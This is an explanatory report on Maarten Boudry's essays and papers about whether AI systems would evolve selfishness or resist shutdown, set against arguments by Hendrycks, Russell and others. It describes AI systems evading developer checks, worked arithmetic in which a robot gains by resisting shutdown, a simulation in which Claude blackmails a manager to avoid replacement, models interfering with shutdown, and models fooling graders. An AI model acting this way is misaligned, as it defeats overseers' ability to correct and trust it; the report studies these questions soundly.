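# Maarten Boudry's columns and essays on AI risk and AI progress

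## Who Maarten Boudry is and where he writes about AI

Maarten Boudry, born in 1984, is a Flemish philosopher of science who writes for the general public about pseudoscience, human progress and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. He argues that a machine will not become selfish or hungry for power just because it becomes clever, and that somebody would have to program such drives into it or let it evolve for many generations outside human control. He has defended versions of this view since 2023, first in an academic paper with the philosopher Simon Friederich and then in several essays. This has led to a dispute with three scientists who find his view too reassuring.

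### Terms the essays rely on

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. People who fear such a system often point out that gorillas are much stronger than humans but live at our mercy. The AI researcher Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the possibility that humans could one day be in the same position.

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. It is trained on huge amounts of text, and its basic skill is continuing a passage plausibly. In SKEPP's *Misvattingen over artificiële intelligentie* ("Misconceptions about artificial intelligence"), a Dutch-language round-up of expert opinion from November 2024, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh stresses that these systems complete text so that it sounds credible, and that credible text can be nonsense. Vincent Ginis, another of the experts, adds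 that the name "large language model" is misleading because the models also analyse data, produce mathematical reasoning and steer robots. Plausible continuation matters a good deal to Boudry because he suspects that when a chatbot lies or threatens somebody in a test, it is continuing the sort of story the testers began.

Natural selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common over generations. It requires variation, offspring that resemble their parents, and some variants out-reproducing others, but nobody has to intend the result. For example, antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria while resistant ones multiply, until the drug stops working. Programs that copy themselves inside a computer can evolve in much the same way, because natural selection doesn't depend on the material. Boudry fully accepts this, which is why he takes one kind of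 AI disaster seriously while dismissing most others.

### Career

Boudry has published more than 50 academic papers, six Dutch books for general readers, and two edited volumes, *Philosophy of Pseudoscience* (2013) and *Science Unlimited?* (2018), according to his speaker's biography for the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that promotes new technologies. He was the first holder of Ghent University's Etienne Vermeersch Chair of Critical Thinking, named after a Flemish philosopher and sceptic.

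The titles of Boudry's Dutch books give a fair idea of his temperament. His Read My Lips speaker profile, *Maarten Boudry*, lists *Waarom de wereld niet naar de knoppen gaat* (2019), roughly "Why the world is not going to the dogs", and *Eerste hulp bij pandemie* (2021), a first-aid book for the pandemic co-written with Joël De Ceulaer. His latest is *Het verraad aan de verlichting* (2025), "The betrayal of the Enlightenment", a plea for a new progress movement.

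The author's note to Boudry's *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* on the website Human Progress lists cultural evolution among his subjects, the study of how ideas, customs and technologies spread and change in ways that resemble biological evolution. This is probably the closest link between his older work and AI, because anyone who works on it has already had to ask when it helps to describe something that is not alive as a product of natural selection and when it misleads.

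In May 2025 the journalist Roan Asselman introduced Boudry as a philosopher at Ghent in an interview for the Dutch opinion site Wynia's Week (Asselman (2025), in *Filosoof Maarten Boudry*). By the end of July 2026 Boudry had left academia "for the time being", as he wrote in *What Does AI Want?*. He still publishes in journals, and had just placed a commentary in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). He continued the argument on Substack, a newsletter platform, because, he said, academic debate is moving there anyway.

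### The pieces on AI

All of the following are in English. Several circulate under more than one title, so there are fewer separate essays than a search suggests.

- 2023: Boudry and Friederich (2023), in *The Selfish Machine?*, asked whether competition between AI developers amounts to natural selection, and whether it would breed selfish machines. This was a preprint. The journal *Philosophical Studies* later published the paper.
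- 27 February 2025: Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, put the question to his Substack readers in plainer form: should anyone be terrified of a computer that surpasses humans on every level? A copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, supplies the date. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, with its line about AI as "our guardians rather than our predators", is a reprint of this essay. Its title is the subtitle of the Substack version, and the openings match apart from small edits.
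- By 30 April 2025: a talk for the Foresight Institute on the same question and with the same argument. Lifeboat Foundation's *Maarten Boudry* (2025) is a repost of the video from that day, so he cannot have given the talk later.
- Between February 2025 and May 2026: Boudry, in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, asked whether an intelligent machine would want to survive. The full essay is on Substack, with an English opening on his Flemish site, maartenboudry.be. The Human Progress version has the slightly different title given above. He wrote it after the essay on the selfish machine, to which he refers back, and before the essay on the brooms, in which he calls it his last post.
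- By 19 May 2026: Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, on Substack, asked whether AI systems are close to "going feral", that is, to escaping human control over which of them reproduce. On that date the online magazine Quillette ran a version of the text (Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026)). The occasion was a PNAS paper on evolvable AI by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, the three scientists mentioned above.
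- By 31 July 2026: in *What Does AI Want?*, on Substack, Boudry asked whether the "goals" of an AI system are goals in the sense in which an animal has them. He was answering the trio's reply to his commentary in PNAS, which condensed the essay on the brooms.

Boudry also writes regularly in Dutch, for newspapers such as *De Standaard*, *De Morgen*, *NRC* and *de Volkskrant* and for the magazine *Knack*. This report draws his views on AI from the English essays, while the Dutch book explains the view of progress behind them.

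### His view of progress

Boudry begins the book with statistics on human progress. Until 1800, nine in ten people lived in extreme poverty, and today fewer than one in ten do. The share of children who die before their fifth birthday has fallen from four in ten to four in a hundred, and to four in a thousand in rich countries. People live more than twice as long as their ancestors did two centuries ago and are thirty times as rich. Boudry acknowledges that misery remains, but argues that this is a bad time to slow progress because so much of that misery is avoidable.

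He is puzzled that self-described progressives attack this story harder than conservatives do. He compares the attack to an autoimmune disease and traces it to postmodernism, to a style of politics that sorts the world into white oppressors and their victims, and to green thought, which bears most directly on technology. He argues that dislike of industry was found mainly on the right until around 1970, when left-wing thinkers began to condemn growth and modern technology and right-wing thinkers warmed to them. He wants growth without limits and more trust in human ingenuity.

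None of the book's five chapters, as he outlines them, is about AI, but one passage anticipates his AI essays. He writes that industrialisation helped make a world without slavery thinkable, because powerful machines could now work tirelessly for everyone in place of other people. His ideal AI is also a willing servant, and he thinks it should never resist being switched off.

Arie Graafland, who reviewed the book warmly for Wynia's Week (Graafland (2025), in *Maarten Boudry pleit overtuigend voor nieuw vooruitgangsgeloof*), reports that the last chapter is about what technology could do and who holds it back. Nuclear energy is the best-known example of a technology held back, and Boudry describes Europe as a continent that has stopped inventing things and strangles what others invent. He writes that if people had always avoided uncertain risks, there would be no refrigerators, vaccines,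 light bulbs or aeroplanes. He told Asselman that he feels at home among ecomodernists, who look to technology and wealth to solve environmental problems. Some of them expect more from renewables and he expects more from nuclear power, but he regards that as a disagreement about how to reach their shared goal of more energy and more prosperity.

### How it colours his reading of AI alarms

Boudry comes close to treating the alarm about AI as another false alarm. He objects to the precautionary principle, the rule that a possible serious harm justifies restricting a technology before anyone has proved the harm, and says that opposition to genetically modified crops, nuclear energy and certain vaccines did great harm. But he says he does not consider the dangers of AI as exaggerated or imaginary as those of the crops or nuclear power. He is open to regulating AI, as with other dangerous research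 such as virology. He also grants that if the experts who foresee catastrophe are right, even the promise of immortality would not justify the gamble.

That concession matters because the record of the past two centuries is weak evidence here. In that time, industrial technology did more good than harm overall, and people survived and learned from plenty of accidents. They could not learn that way from a technology that caused an irreversible catastrophe, and the average outcome of earlier inventions does not establish how likely such a catastrophe is.

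The book more strongly influences how Boudry explains other people's views on AI. He attributes hostility to progress to the culture of the people who feel it, and he explains fear of AI in a similar way. Humans evolved to have drives for dominance and self-preservation, he argues, and they project both onto machines. This may well be true of many people, but it does not show that they are wrong, since a fear can have a silly origin and still be correct. To show that machines lack such drives, he needs a separate argument, which he takes from evolutionary biology. Whether that argument is sound does not depend on his optimism about other things.

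He applies the diagnosis to experts too. He thinks that predicting what a future AI would want requires knowing not only how neural networks work but also what it means for any system to have goals or interests. On that question, he trusts psychologists and biologists more than engineers. Graafland makes much the same complaint about Boudry. The book describes science as careful observation with objective instruments plus peer review. Graafland finds this too simple because observers need concepts before they know what to look for, a point Boudry does take into account at least when writing about AI.

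Graafland also thinks that Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) was the model for the book. Pinker's influence extends to the AI essays, where Boudry cites him for the claim that "superintelligence" is an incoherent term with a comic-book prefix.

### The benefits and pace of AI

Boudry is an optimist about technology, but he writes surprisingly little in these essays about the benefits of AI. His main discussion of them comes at the end of the 2025 essay. In the version reprinted by Human Progress, he suggests that superintelligent but docile machines could protect humanity from asteroid impacts, supervolcano eruptions and hostile intelligences from elsewhere in the universe. These dangers are remote, and he doesn't estimate what AI might do for growth or medicine, the measures by which he judges other technologies. In 2026 he describes a more immediate use, as he expects people to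 need well-behaved AI systems to hunt down any that escape.

He also does not forecast how fast AI will advance. He regards human-level intelligence as an arbitrary threshold, and he doubts that greater ability alone makes AI more dangerous. His example is the chess computer, which has far surpassed the best grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. He finds it very implausible that a rogue system could improve itself so quickly that nobody has time to respond, a scenario known as a "fast takeoff". The only trend he cites is reassuring. Following the writer Will Rinehart, he says that newer models score better on tests of alignment (how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it), partly because of commercial pressure.

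Boudry's central claim since 2023 has been that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but that the way companies now develop AI does not amount to it. In 2025 he used the word "superintelligent" freely, even in the title of his talk, but by mid-2026 he was adding "whatever that means". This is slightly awkward for his older essay, whose hopeful ending depends on superintelligent guardians. He also now thinks an escape is more likely. His 2025 essay ends by assuring readers that there was no sign of AI heading towards open-ended Darwinian competition anytime soon. In the essay on the brooms, he still denies that current techniques have brought the world to the verge of it, but he finds it plausible that self-replicating systems are bound to get loose at some point, by accident or because somebody releases them. He expects a long arms race to follow, like the one between computer viruses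 and the people who fight them, rather than the end of the world.

Rapid progress in AI may cause Boudry more trouble than he allows. In *What Does AI Want?* he says that a language model, if nobody asks it anything, will sit there impassively until the end of time. One reader commented that this described the chatbots of a year or so earlier. Companies now build agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps without a new instruction for each, and the reader said the length of task they can handle doubles about every seven months. Agents weaken the picture of a machine that wants nothing because it does nothing, which Boudry relies on quite often. They don't affect his argument about natural selection, because people still build them and choose to release them.

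## Would AI systems evolve to be selfish? The 2024 paper and the 2025 essay

For a long time, Boudry's main reason for not fearing intelligent machines was that nobody was putting them through natural selection, and he assumed that hardly anything else could make them selfish. Then he read a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who argued that AI companies were already subjecting their systems to natural selection without meaning to. Boudry teamed up with Friederich, who had published on AI safety, to find out whether Hendrycks was right.

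### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Building altruistic systems doesn't help much, because other developers will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

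He uses "selfish" to mean behaving in ways that spread one's own information (an animal's genes, or an AI system's code and design) at the expense of others. This doesn't require bad intentions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by a rival because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner, and a lion with a gene for kindness to all cubs would leave fewer offspring. The definition is so broad that an AI system that takes over a clerk's job counts as selfish, even if it has no concept of a clerk.

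Hendrycks relies on the three conditions for natural selection as the geneticist Richard Lewontin formulated them in 1970, and argues that AI will meet each one:

- Variation: AI agents will differ in their goals and abilities, not least because an army and a car manufacturer want different things from them.
- Retention: developers modify old models and reuse their designs and training data. Exact copying is unnecessary.
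- Differential fitness: some products will spread more than others, because customers adopt the better ones and competitors imitate them.

In an appendix, Hendrycks adds that natural selection acts on a trait only if the trait itself is part of the reason its bearers spread. If a chatbot spreads only because its maker also sells a popular phone, natural selection isn't acting on the chatbot's manners. The underlying mathematics is the Price equation. In the simplest case, where offspring inherit a trait unchanged, the trait's average value changes in one generation by Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*, where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and *w̄* is the average number of copies. Any trait that correlates with leaving more copies therefore becomes more common.

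Hendrycks expects competition between firms to drive the process. A firm first lets an AI system write emails, then lets it design advertising campaigns, and eventually gives it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Each step saves money, so firms that refuse fall behind. Some firms also loosen the rules they give their systems, for example from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law". A system with the looser rule has more options and will tend to do slightly better. Armies face a harsher version of the same pressure. Leaders who are certain to lose a war without their AI may well accept what they see as a 10% chance of losing control of it.

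Hendrycks argues that selection would favour selfish AI systems. If one system is easy to switch off and another is so entangled in daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance, people will switch off the first more often, and the second kind will spread. A system that only appears useful can also spread, as long as its users can't tell the difference. He doubts that what makes animals and people kind to one another would make AI systems kind to humans. Animals help those who can help them back, but humans may soon have nothing to offer. Animals also help their relatives, but an AI system's relatives are other AI systems. Groups whose members cooperate can beat groups whose members don't, but the best group may contain no humans. Moral reasoning would protect people only if there are moral truths to discover, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them.

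Hendrycks concludes that since the three conditions will hold, the only open question is how strong the evolutionary pressure will be. Boudry and Friederich think the kind of selection matters at least as much as its strength.

### Darwinian space

Boudry and Friederich (2024) replied in the journal *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that these are a bare minimum that very different processes can meet. They sort such processes using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space" of evolving populations. Each dimension is one way a process can be more or less like textbook natural selection.

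One dimension is how accurately individuals copy themselves. Copying has to be good but not perfect, since without errors there would be nothing new to select. Another is whether small changes in design make small differences to success. A third is whether special parts handle reproduction, as egg and sperm cells do. A fourth is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Empires are a marginal case because they grow and conquer but don't have offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they spread without mutating.

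AI development differs from textbook evolution by natural selection in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from one another, especially when somebody releases a model openly, so a system can inherit features from several lineages. Engineers often replace a whole design, whereas evolution modifies existing ones gradually. It is also unclear whether new variants will come from copying errors, as mutations do, or from designers. But these differences seem to have little effect on whether AI systems would evolve to be selfish. Bacteria also pass genes to one another, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and they still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

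Their argument depends on whether selection involves foresight. In the wild, a variant persists if it leaves copies, so traits that help it survive and seize resources tend to accumulate. When a breeder decides which variants reproduce, the traits that persist are those the breeder likes, which may be the opposite of what works in the wild. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases. The two authors therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection", using the broad one to show that it applies to AI and the narrow one, blind selection, to show that it breeds selfishness.

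### Domestication and going feral

Their model of selection with foresight is animal domestication. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates, while AI systems are so far fully domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and made slightly different copies of itself. Some engineers let programs evolve to find good solutions, but they still decide which programs to keep.

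For thousands of years, people have killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, and most breeds are now meek as a result. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", because the outcome depends on what the breeders want. Some breeders want fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

Whether AI systems evolve to be selfish also depends on who breeds them. In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar line between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, but they find the comparison with domestic animals too reassuring. They say that when anyone can download, copy and change a model, the process looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replied in 2026 that thousands of people who never coordinated bred the old varieties of dogs and crops, and that breeders with different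 tastes are less likely to converge on a single selfish type. This is a good answer to the claim that AI in general will become selfish, but it is less reassuring about the worst case, because the most careless breeder can ignore the others' standards.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems might well evolve to seek dominance and fight attempts to switch them off if nobody controlled their reproduction. Such systems would have gone feral, copying themselves without supervision, varying, and competing for computing power and money over many generations. The paper takes an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army breeding the "ultimate soldier" in a walled robot factory. Millions of robots fight for control of the factory, and the winners print their offspring.

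They doubt, however, that an escape would necessarily lead to blind selection, because a very intelligent AI system would probably plan its successors instead of leaving them to chance. They even suspect that natural selection is losing its influence on the planet, as people already control the breeding of livestock and now deliberately redesign many of their own traditions. They call this speculative, and it offers little protection anyway, because if an AI system chose its own successors, humans would no longer be the breeders. The two authors accept that people should take such scenarios seriously, but they don't count them as Darwinian.

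### Would developers notice?

Breeders can only select against traits they can see. They can easily tell that a dog bites, but an AI system might behave well whenever someone is testing it. Hendrycks compares this to the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise again on the road. He also points out that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without getting rid of it, since aggressive people can behave well when they expect to be caught.

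Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument threatens to be circular. An AI system that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, so the hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require deception to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it at any stage, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

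Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 AI systems belongs to an evasive variant, which is slightly better at getting past the checks that lead developers to withdraw a system. If this variant leaves 10% more copies per generation than the ordinary kind, its share of all systems rises by only a hundredth of a percentage point in the first generation. But it reaches about 10% after 50 generations and about 93% after 100.

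If developers find and delete a fraction *d* of the evasive copies in each generation, the growth factor becomes 1.1 × (1 − *d*), which falls below 1 once *d* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. The variant slowly declines if developers catch 1 evasive copy in 10. If they catch 1 in 20, it still spreads, and makes up between 7% and 8% of all systems after 100 generations. If developers also delete 5% of the ordinary copies by accident, they have to catch about 14% of the evasive ones to stop the variant's share from growing.

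These figures help Boudry in one respect, because they show that developers can be far from perfect and still win. But he needs developers to catch a variant whose only advantage is being hard to catch. His charge of circularity doesn't remove the problem, because the variant needs no motive and might simply have faults that the usual tests don't reveal. In the essay on the brooms, Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce deception without intention, and he answers that AI companies retrain models that deceive. Retraining does select against deception, but only against deception that somebody has found.

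The length of a generation also matters. If a generation is a new model from a large company, 50 generations give developers years to discover problems. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that modify themselves up to thousands of times an hour, and at 1,000 changes an hour, 50 generations take three minutes. This is probably the best reason to take Boudry's distinction seriously, because as long as a person has to approve each new generation, the process is slow enough for people to interrupt it.

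### Would buyers mind?

Developers also have to want to remove the trait. Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding and answered it in an appendix. He argues that people who seem to control AI development are often just doing what competition requires, so it matters little whether their choices are called artificial or natural selection. Selecting against selfishness may make a firm's product less competitive, and then another firm will sell the selfish version. Once people depend on a system, it may be too late to select at all.

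Boudry and Friederich respond with the examples of aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care so much about safety. The Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although its critics expected competition to erode safety standards. So competition doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous if customers, regulators and courts punish the dangerous versions.

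The proviso is a large one. An airline's customers are on board when the plane crashes, and everybody hears about it. With AI, the buyer may benefit while somebody else is harmed, or the harm may be too gradual for anyone to notice. Hendrycks gives many examples of traits that buyers might like. People will grow attached to a chatbot that is charming or imitates a dead relative, and they will object when somebody wants to switch it off. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, describes AI systems that help people build AI that is more intelligent but harder to understand. An engineer might be delighted with such a system, even though it makes the next generation harder to control.

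Nuclear energy is an odd example for Boudry to choose. In the 2025 essay he says that, apart from the technology's intrinsic safety, its record improved mainly because the public feared radiation, a fear that environmentalists stoked. He thinks the resulting rules went much too far. If he is right about why the record improved, the history of nuclear power shows that frightened citizens and strict regulators can make an industry safe. It is weaker evidence of what an AI company would do if people took Boudry's advice and worried less.

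The paper lists two reasons why AI may be harder to regulate than aeroplanes or reactors. AI has so many uses that nobody can list all the ways it might fail, and its developers don't fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders were in the same position for most of history. They knew nothing about DNA, and their potatoes sometimes turned out poisonous, but their selection still wasn't blind. That is true, but anyone who ate a poisonous potato soon found out. Even a breeder with foresight would miss a trait that nobody can see and that causes no immediate trouble.

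Müller and colleagues take the objection about markets further. They say that even if an AI company selects for docility, the platforms that use its models may select for engagement, and markets may reward whoever releases a product first. Boudry grants this but says it isn't blind selection. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible, and the harm came from people who wanted profits. He thinks calling such products selfish is no more useful than saying that poodles' genes manipulate people by making the dogs fluffy.

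Boudry is right about cigarettes, but the example also shows that harm can occur without the kind of evolution he rules out. People chose every feature of the cigarette with foresight, and it has killed an enormous number of smokers. If AI develops in the same way, Boudry will have been right that it didn't evolve a will of its own, but people may still end up with AI systems that are very hard to give up. Hendrycks would call those systems selfish. The two men partly disagree about what "selfish" means, since Boudry uses it for a drive inside the machine and Hendrycks for any behaviour that helps the machine spread at people's expense. Boudry's argument works much better against the first kind of selfishness than the second.

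### From the paper to the essay

In the Substack essay, Boudry keeps the paper's outline: Lewontin's conditions, Darwinian space, the examples of dogs, airlines and reactors, and the warning about blind evolution. He reduces Darwinian space more or less to one question, whether selection is blind or guided, which is sensible because the rest of the scheme added little to the argument.

His more damaging cuts include the discussion of AI systems that understand how people are selecting them and hide their motives, the reply about circularity, and the two reasons why AI may be harder to regulate than older technologies. As a result, readers of the essay don't see the strongest objections to the paper's argument. The shorter version that Human Progress published also drops Darwinian space, the airlines and the reactors, so its case rests almost entirely on the comparison with dogs.

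The essay is also more confident in tone than the paper. In the paper, Boudry and his co-author say that nobody has yet made a compelling case that market competition will produce selfish AI. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post about the paper, the editor of the journal's special issue on AI safety judged that the paper had exposed serious problems in the evolutionary argument. In the essay, Boudry says that the argument "rests on a misunderstanding of natural selection". This is a little unfair to Hendrycks, who knew the distinction between natural and artificial selection and explained why he ignored it. In the abstract of his Foresight talk, Boudry wrote that AI systems are "unlikely to become selfish or power-hungry" even in a highly competitive race. But the paper only finds a gap in an argument for the danger, which does not show that the danger is unlikely.

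Boudry adds that companies rush to update chatbots that encourage suicide or urge a journalist to leave his wife, which is fair evidence that companies select against some kinds of bad behaviour. He argues that even hostile governments don't want AI that pursues its own desires. This is surely true, but Hendrycks never said they did. The leaders in Hendrycks's example accept a risk of losing control because they are afraid of losing a war.

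The most interesting addition is about the limits of domestication. Dogs still bite sometimes, and cattle still struggle before slaughter, because breeders have never quite removed the traits inherited from wild ancestors. Boudry's model for a properly docile AI is a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that sincerely wants to be eaten and recommends its best cuts to the diners. AI has no wild ancestors, so it may be easier than a cow to keep docile. A reader of the essay on the brooms made the related point that feral dogs still wag their tails, and that an AI system that escaped would also start out with the traits people had given it. It might lose them, though, if less docile variants left more copies.

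Friederich is much more worried about AI than Boudry. Boudry describes their work together as a somewhat competitive collaboration in which each had been trying for years to persuade the other. By Boudry's account, they met halfway. Boudry now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously than he did before reading Hendrycks. Friederich worries less that evolution will make AI selfish, but he still fears other routes to catastrophe, which their paper was not meant to rule out.

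## Would an intelligent machine want to survive? The essay on HAL 9000

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the crew of a spacecraft decide to disconnect their computer, HAL 9000, after it makes an error. HAL eavesdrops on them and starts killing them. One astronaut reaches its memory and removes the modules one by one, while HAL pleads with him and says it is afraid. Boudry opens his essay on machine survival with this scene because he thinks HAL behaves like an animal and real machines have no reason to do so.

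Boudry acknowledges in the Human Progress version that the evolutionary argument he and Friederich answered is probably not the most influential reason to fear a machine that won't let people switch it off. The better-known argument doesn't involve natural selection, so he needed a new reply.

### Fetching the coffee

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with almost any final goal have reason to seek survival, resources and power. Boudry credits it to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. A goal is instrumental if somebody pursues it for the sake of something else, the way most people want money for what it buys. Stuart Russell's example is a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Even without fearing death, the robot has reason to avoid losing power once it works out that it couldn't deliver coffee without it. By the same reasoning,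 it has grounds to acquire resources, to become more capable, and to stop anybody from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would no longer fetch coffee.

Suppose a robot sent for coffee succeeds with probability *p* if it stays on, and its owner will switch it off on the way with probability *q*. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it gets the coffee with probability *p*(1 − *q*). If it can disable the switch without otherwise affecting its chances, it gets the coffee with probability *p*, which is higher whenever *q* is above zero. The same holds for a robot that makes paperclips or forecasts the weather, and it doesn't depend on the robot's origins. Even if Boudry and Friederich are right about everything in their paper, the robot would therefore still have a reason to disable the switch.

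A reader of the essay pointed Boudry to Alex Turner, who proved a more general result about idealised decision problems. For most possible goals in these problems, the best strategy is to keep options open and avoid shutdown. For example, shutdown might lead to one outcome, while staying on leaves three others to choose from. If each of the four is equally likely to be the one an agent values most, staying on is the better choice in three cases out of four.

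*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's distinction between the claim that power would be useful for a wide range of goals and the claim that superintelligent agents will actually pursue it. Turner's result supports the first claim, which Boudry hardly disputes. He denies that AI systems must have the kind of goal that would make them pursue power.

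### Boudry's answer

Boudry argues that animals evolved to put survival first because they usually have to stay alive to pass on their genes. The drive to stay alive shapes everything most animals do, though there are exceptions, such as the honeybee that dies when it stings. Humans also resist people who try to change their goals, though a cult leader occasionally talks somebody into suicide. Until recently, nobody had met any other kind of agent, so people expect a digital one to be the same.

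His counterexample is a chess program. Saying that it "wants" to win helps to predict its moves, but that goal applies only within one game, and no chess engine resists being turned off just before checkmate. Boudry thinks designers should make the goals of more advanced systems conditional too, so that a system pursues them only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. He would add an explicit rule against resisting shutdown, with a reward of zero for breaking it, and drop Isaac Asimov's fictional Third Law of Robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence.

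The chess example is weaker than it looks. A chess engine can only choose chess moves, so it would leave its plug unguarded even if it "wanted" to win at any cost. But an AI agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to interfere with the things that could stop it.

When readers of the Human Progress newsletter challenged him, Boudry gave another example, an intelligent drone ordered to find its target and blow itself up. Such a drone has no instinct for self-preservation. But as one reader answered, it can't explode before it reaches the target. Until then, it has the same reason as the coffee robot to stay in working order. Boudry replied that the drone wouldn't care if somebody overruled the order and switched it off, which is true if its makers have managed to give it a conditional goal.

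Another reader objected that the goals a system learns in training may differ from the ones its designers intended. Engineers train a language model by rewarding some outputs and not others, rather than by writing its goals line by line. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it does.

The coffee robot shows why this matters for Boudry's rule. A robot that wants coffee only if it hasn't resisted anyone never gains by resisting. But suppose it has learned to want the reward, which it loses if somebody switches it off. If *q* is the chance of shutdown and *d* is the chance that its overseers notice resistance, it gets the reward with probability *p*(1 − *d*) when it resists and *p*(1 − *q*) when it obeys, so it gains by resisting whenever *d* is smaller than *q*. With a 30% chance of shutdown and a 20% chance of being noticed, for example, the robot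 does better by resisting.

Eric Drexler, whose essay on AI and evolution Boudry recommends, is more careful. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2026) calls the arguments for instrumental convergence "correct given their conditions". The main condition is that a system acts on a final goal instead of just reasoning about one. Drexler thinks current methods don't produce survival drives by default, but he accepts that self-preserving behaviour can still arise, such as when a system learns by trial and reward or imitates people. Boudry doesn't mention this concession, and his essay is subtitled "Against instrumental convergence" on Human Progress.

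Drexler adds that he only needs to show that some highly capable designs stay under control, because his opponents claim that danger is unavoidable. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks catastrophe is inevitable, but it is little help in predicting which designs companies will choose.

### Two senses of "goal"

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry blames the word "goal" for much of the confusion. An animal's goals are drives that it takes from one situation to the next, and they belong to a self that wants to go on existing. A digital system's goals are narrow, context-dependent targets, with no self involved. He argues that almost all AI takeover stories begin with a programmed target and turn it into an animal's drive without acknowledging the change.

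This is a useful warning, but Russell's robot has only a goal and enough understanding to see what could stop it from succeeding, without a self or an animal's drives. Boudry's argument works only if AI systems are also too short-sighted to act on that understanding, and people can find that out only by testing them.

He makes a similar distinction about deception. In biology, he says, deception means sending false information to aid one's own survival or reproduction. A moth doesn't know that its wings carry a misleading pattern, but its genes become more common if the pattern works. A language model in use doesn't benefit in this way, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had written that deception already emerges from training. Boudry replies that training produces only the appearance of deception, as when a chatbot declares its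 love.

A poker program has no stake in its own replication either, but its bluffs still win money from its opponents. If "deception" requires such a stake, people will need another word for what the program does, and will still want to know how often AI systems do it. Boudry also limits his claim to models that companies have already released. During training, an answer that fools the grader (the person or program that scores it) strengthens the parameters that produced it, so fooling the grader does affect the finished model.

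Boudry quotes Drexler's point that selection in machine learning works on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that must survive. This is a good reason to doubt that training produces a survival instinct, but it doesn't show that a model won't learn to mislead its grader. Boudry also takes from Drexler the idea of compound systems, in which dozens of models may start up for a brief task and then disappear, so there is no lasting entity at the centre that could want to stay alive.

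The same question came up in a dispute over AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Séb Krier of Google objected that the project assumes AI capabilities must come as "a unitary entity with drives of its own". In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the project asked how else anyone is supposed to talk about AI behaviour and pointed out that people inside the AI companies also speak of motivations. It added that its scenario contains many AIs with many different goals.

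Boudry is right that the addition misses Krier's point, which was to question whether any single system is coherent enough to count as an agent, however many systems there are. But the project's main defence doesn't depend on animal drives. It rests on the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating something as if it had beliefs and desires to predict what it will do. Boudry finds this stance helpful with chess programs, as long as nobody takes it too literally. That leaves a practical disagreement about how well we can predict what AI systems do by describing them as having goals.

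### Is it only role-play?

In a simulation that worries many people, Anthropic's model Claude managed the email of a fictional company. Claude learned that a manager planned to replace it, found evidence that he was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. Boudry says that every detail of the story pointed towards blackmail, and that sympathetic colleagues talked about the shutdown as if it were the execution of a friend. He thinks the threat merely continued that story, and he quotes Krier's remark that a model would just as readily produce romance in a romance novel.

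He has a good case that this test reveals little about any lasting wish to live. But his claim that today's language models "remain completely indifferent to being interrupted or shut down" is false as a description of their behavior. In experiments by Palisade Research, several leading models sometimes interfered with being shut down.

When a reader told him about these results, Boudry replied in the comments on the Human Progress newsletter that they didn't affect his main point. He said the same models comply when the wording or framing changes, so they have no stable drive to stay alive. The reader agreed that they have no such drive but said a model that sometimes resists is not completely indifferent. Boudry said "Fair enough", then compared the models to a chatbot that writes love letters without being in love.

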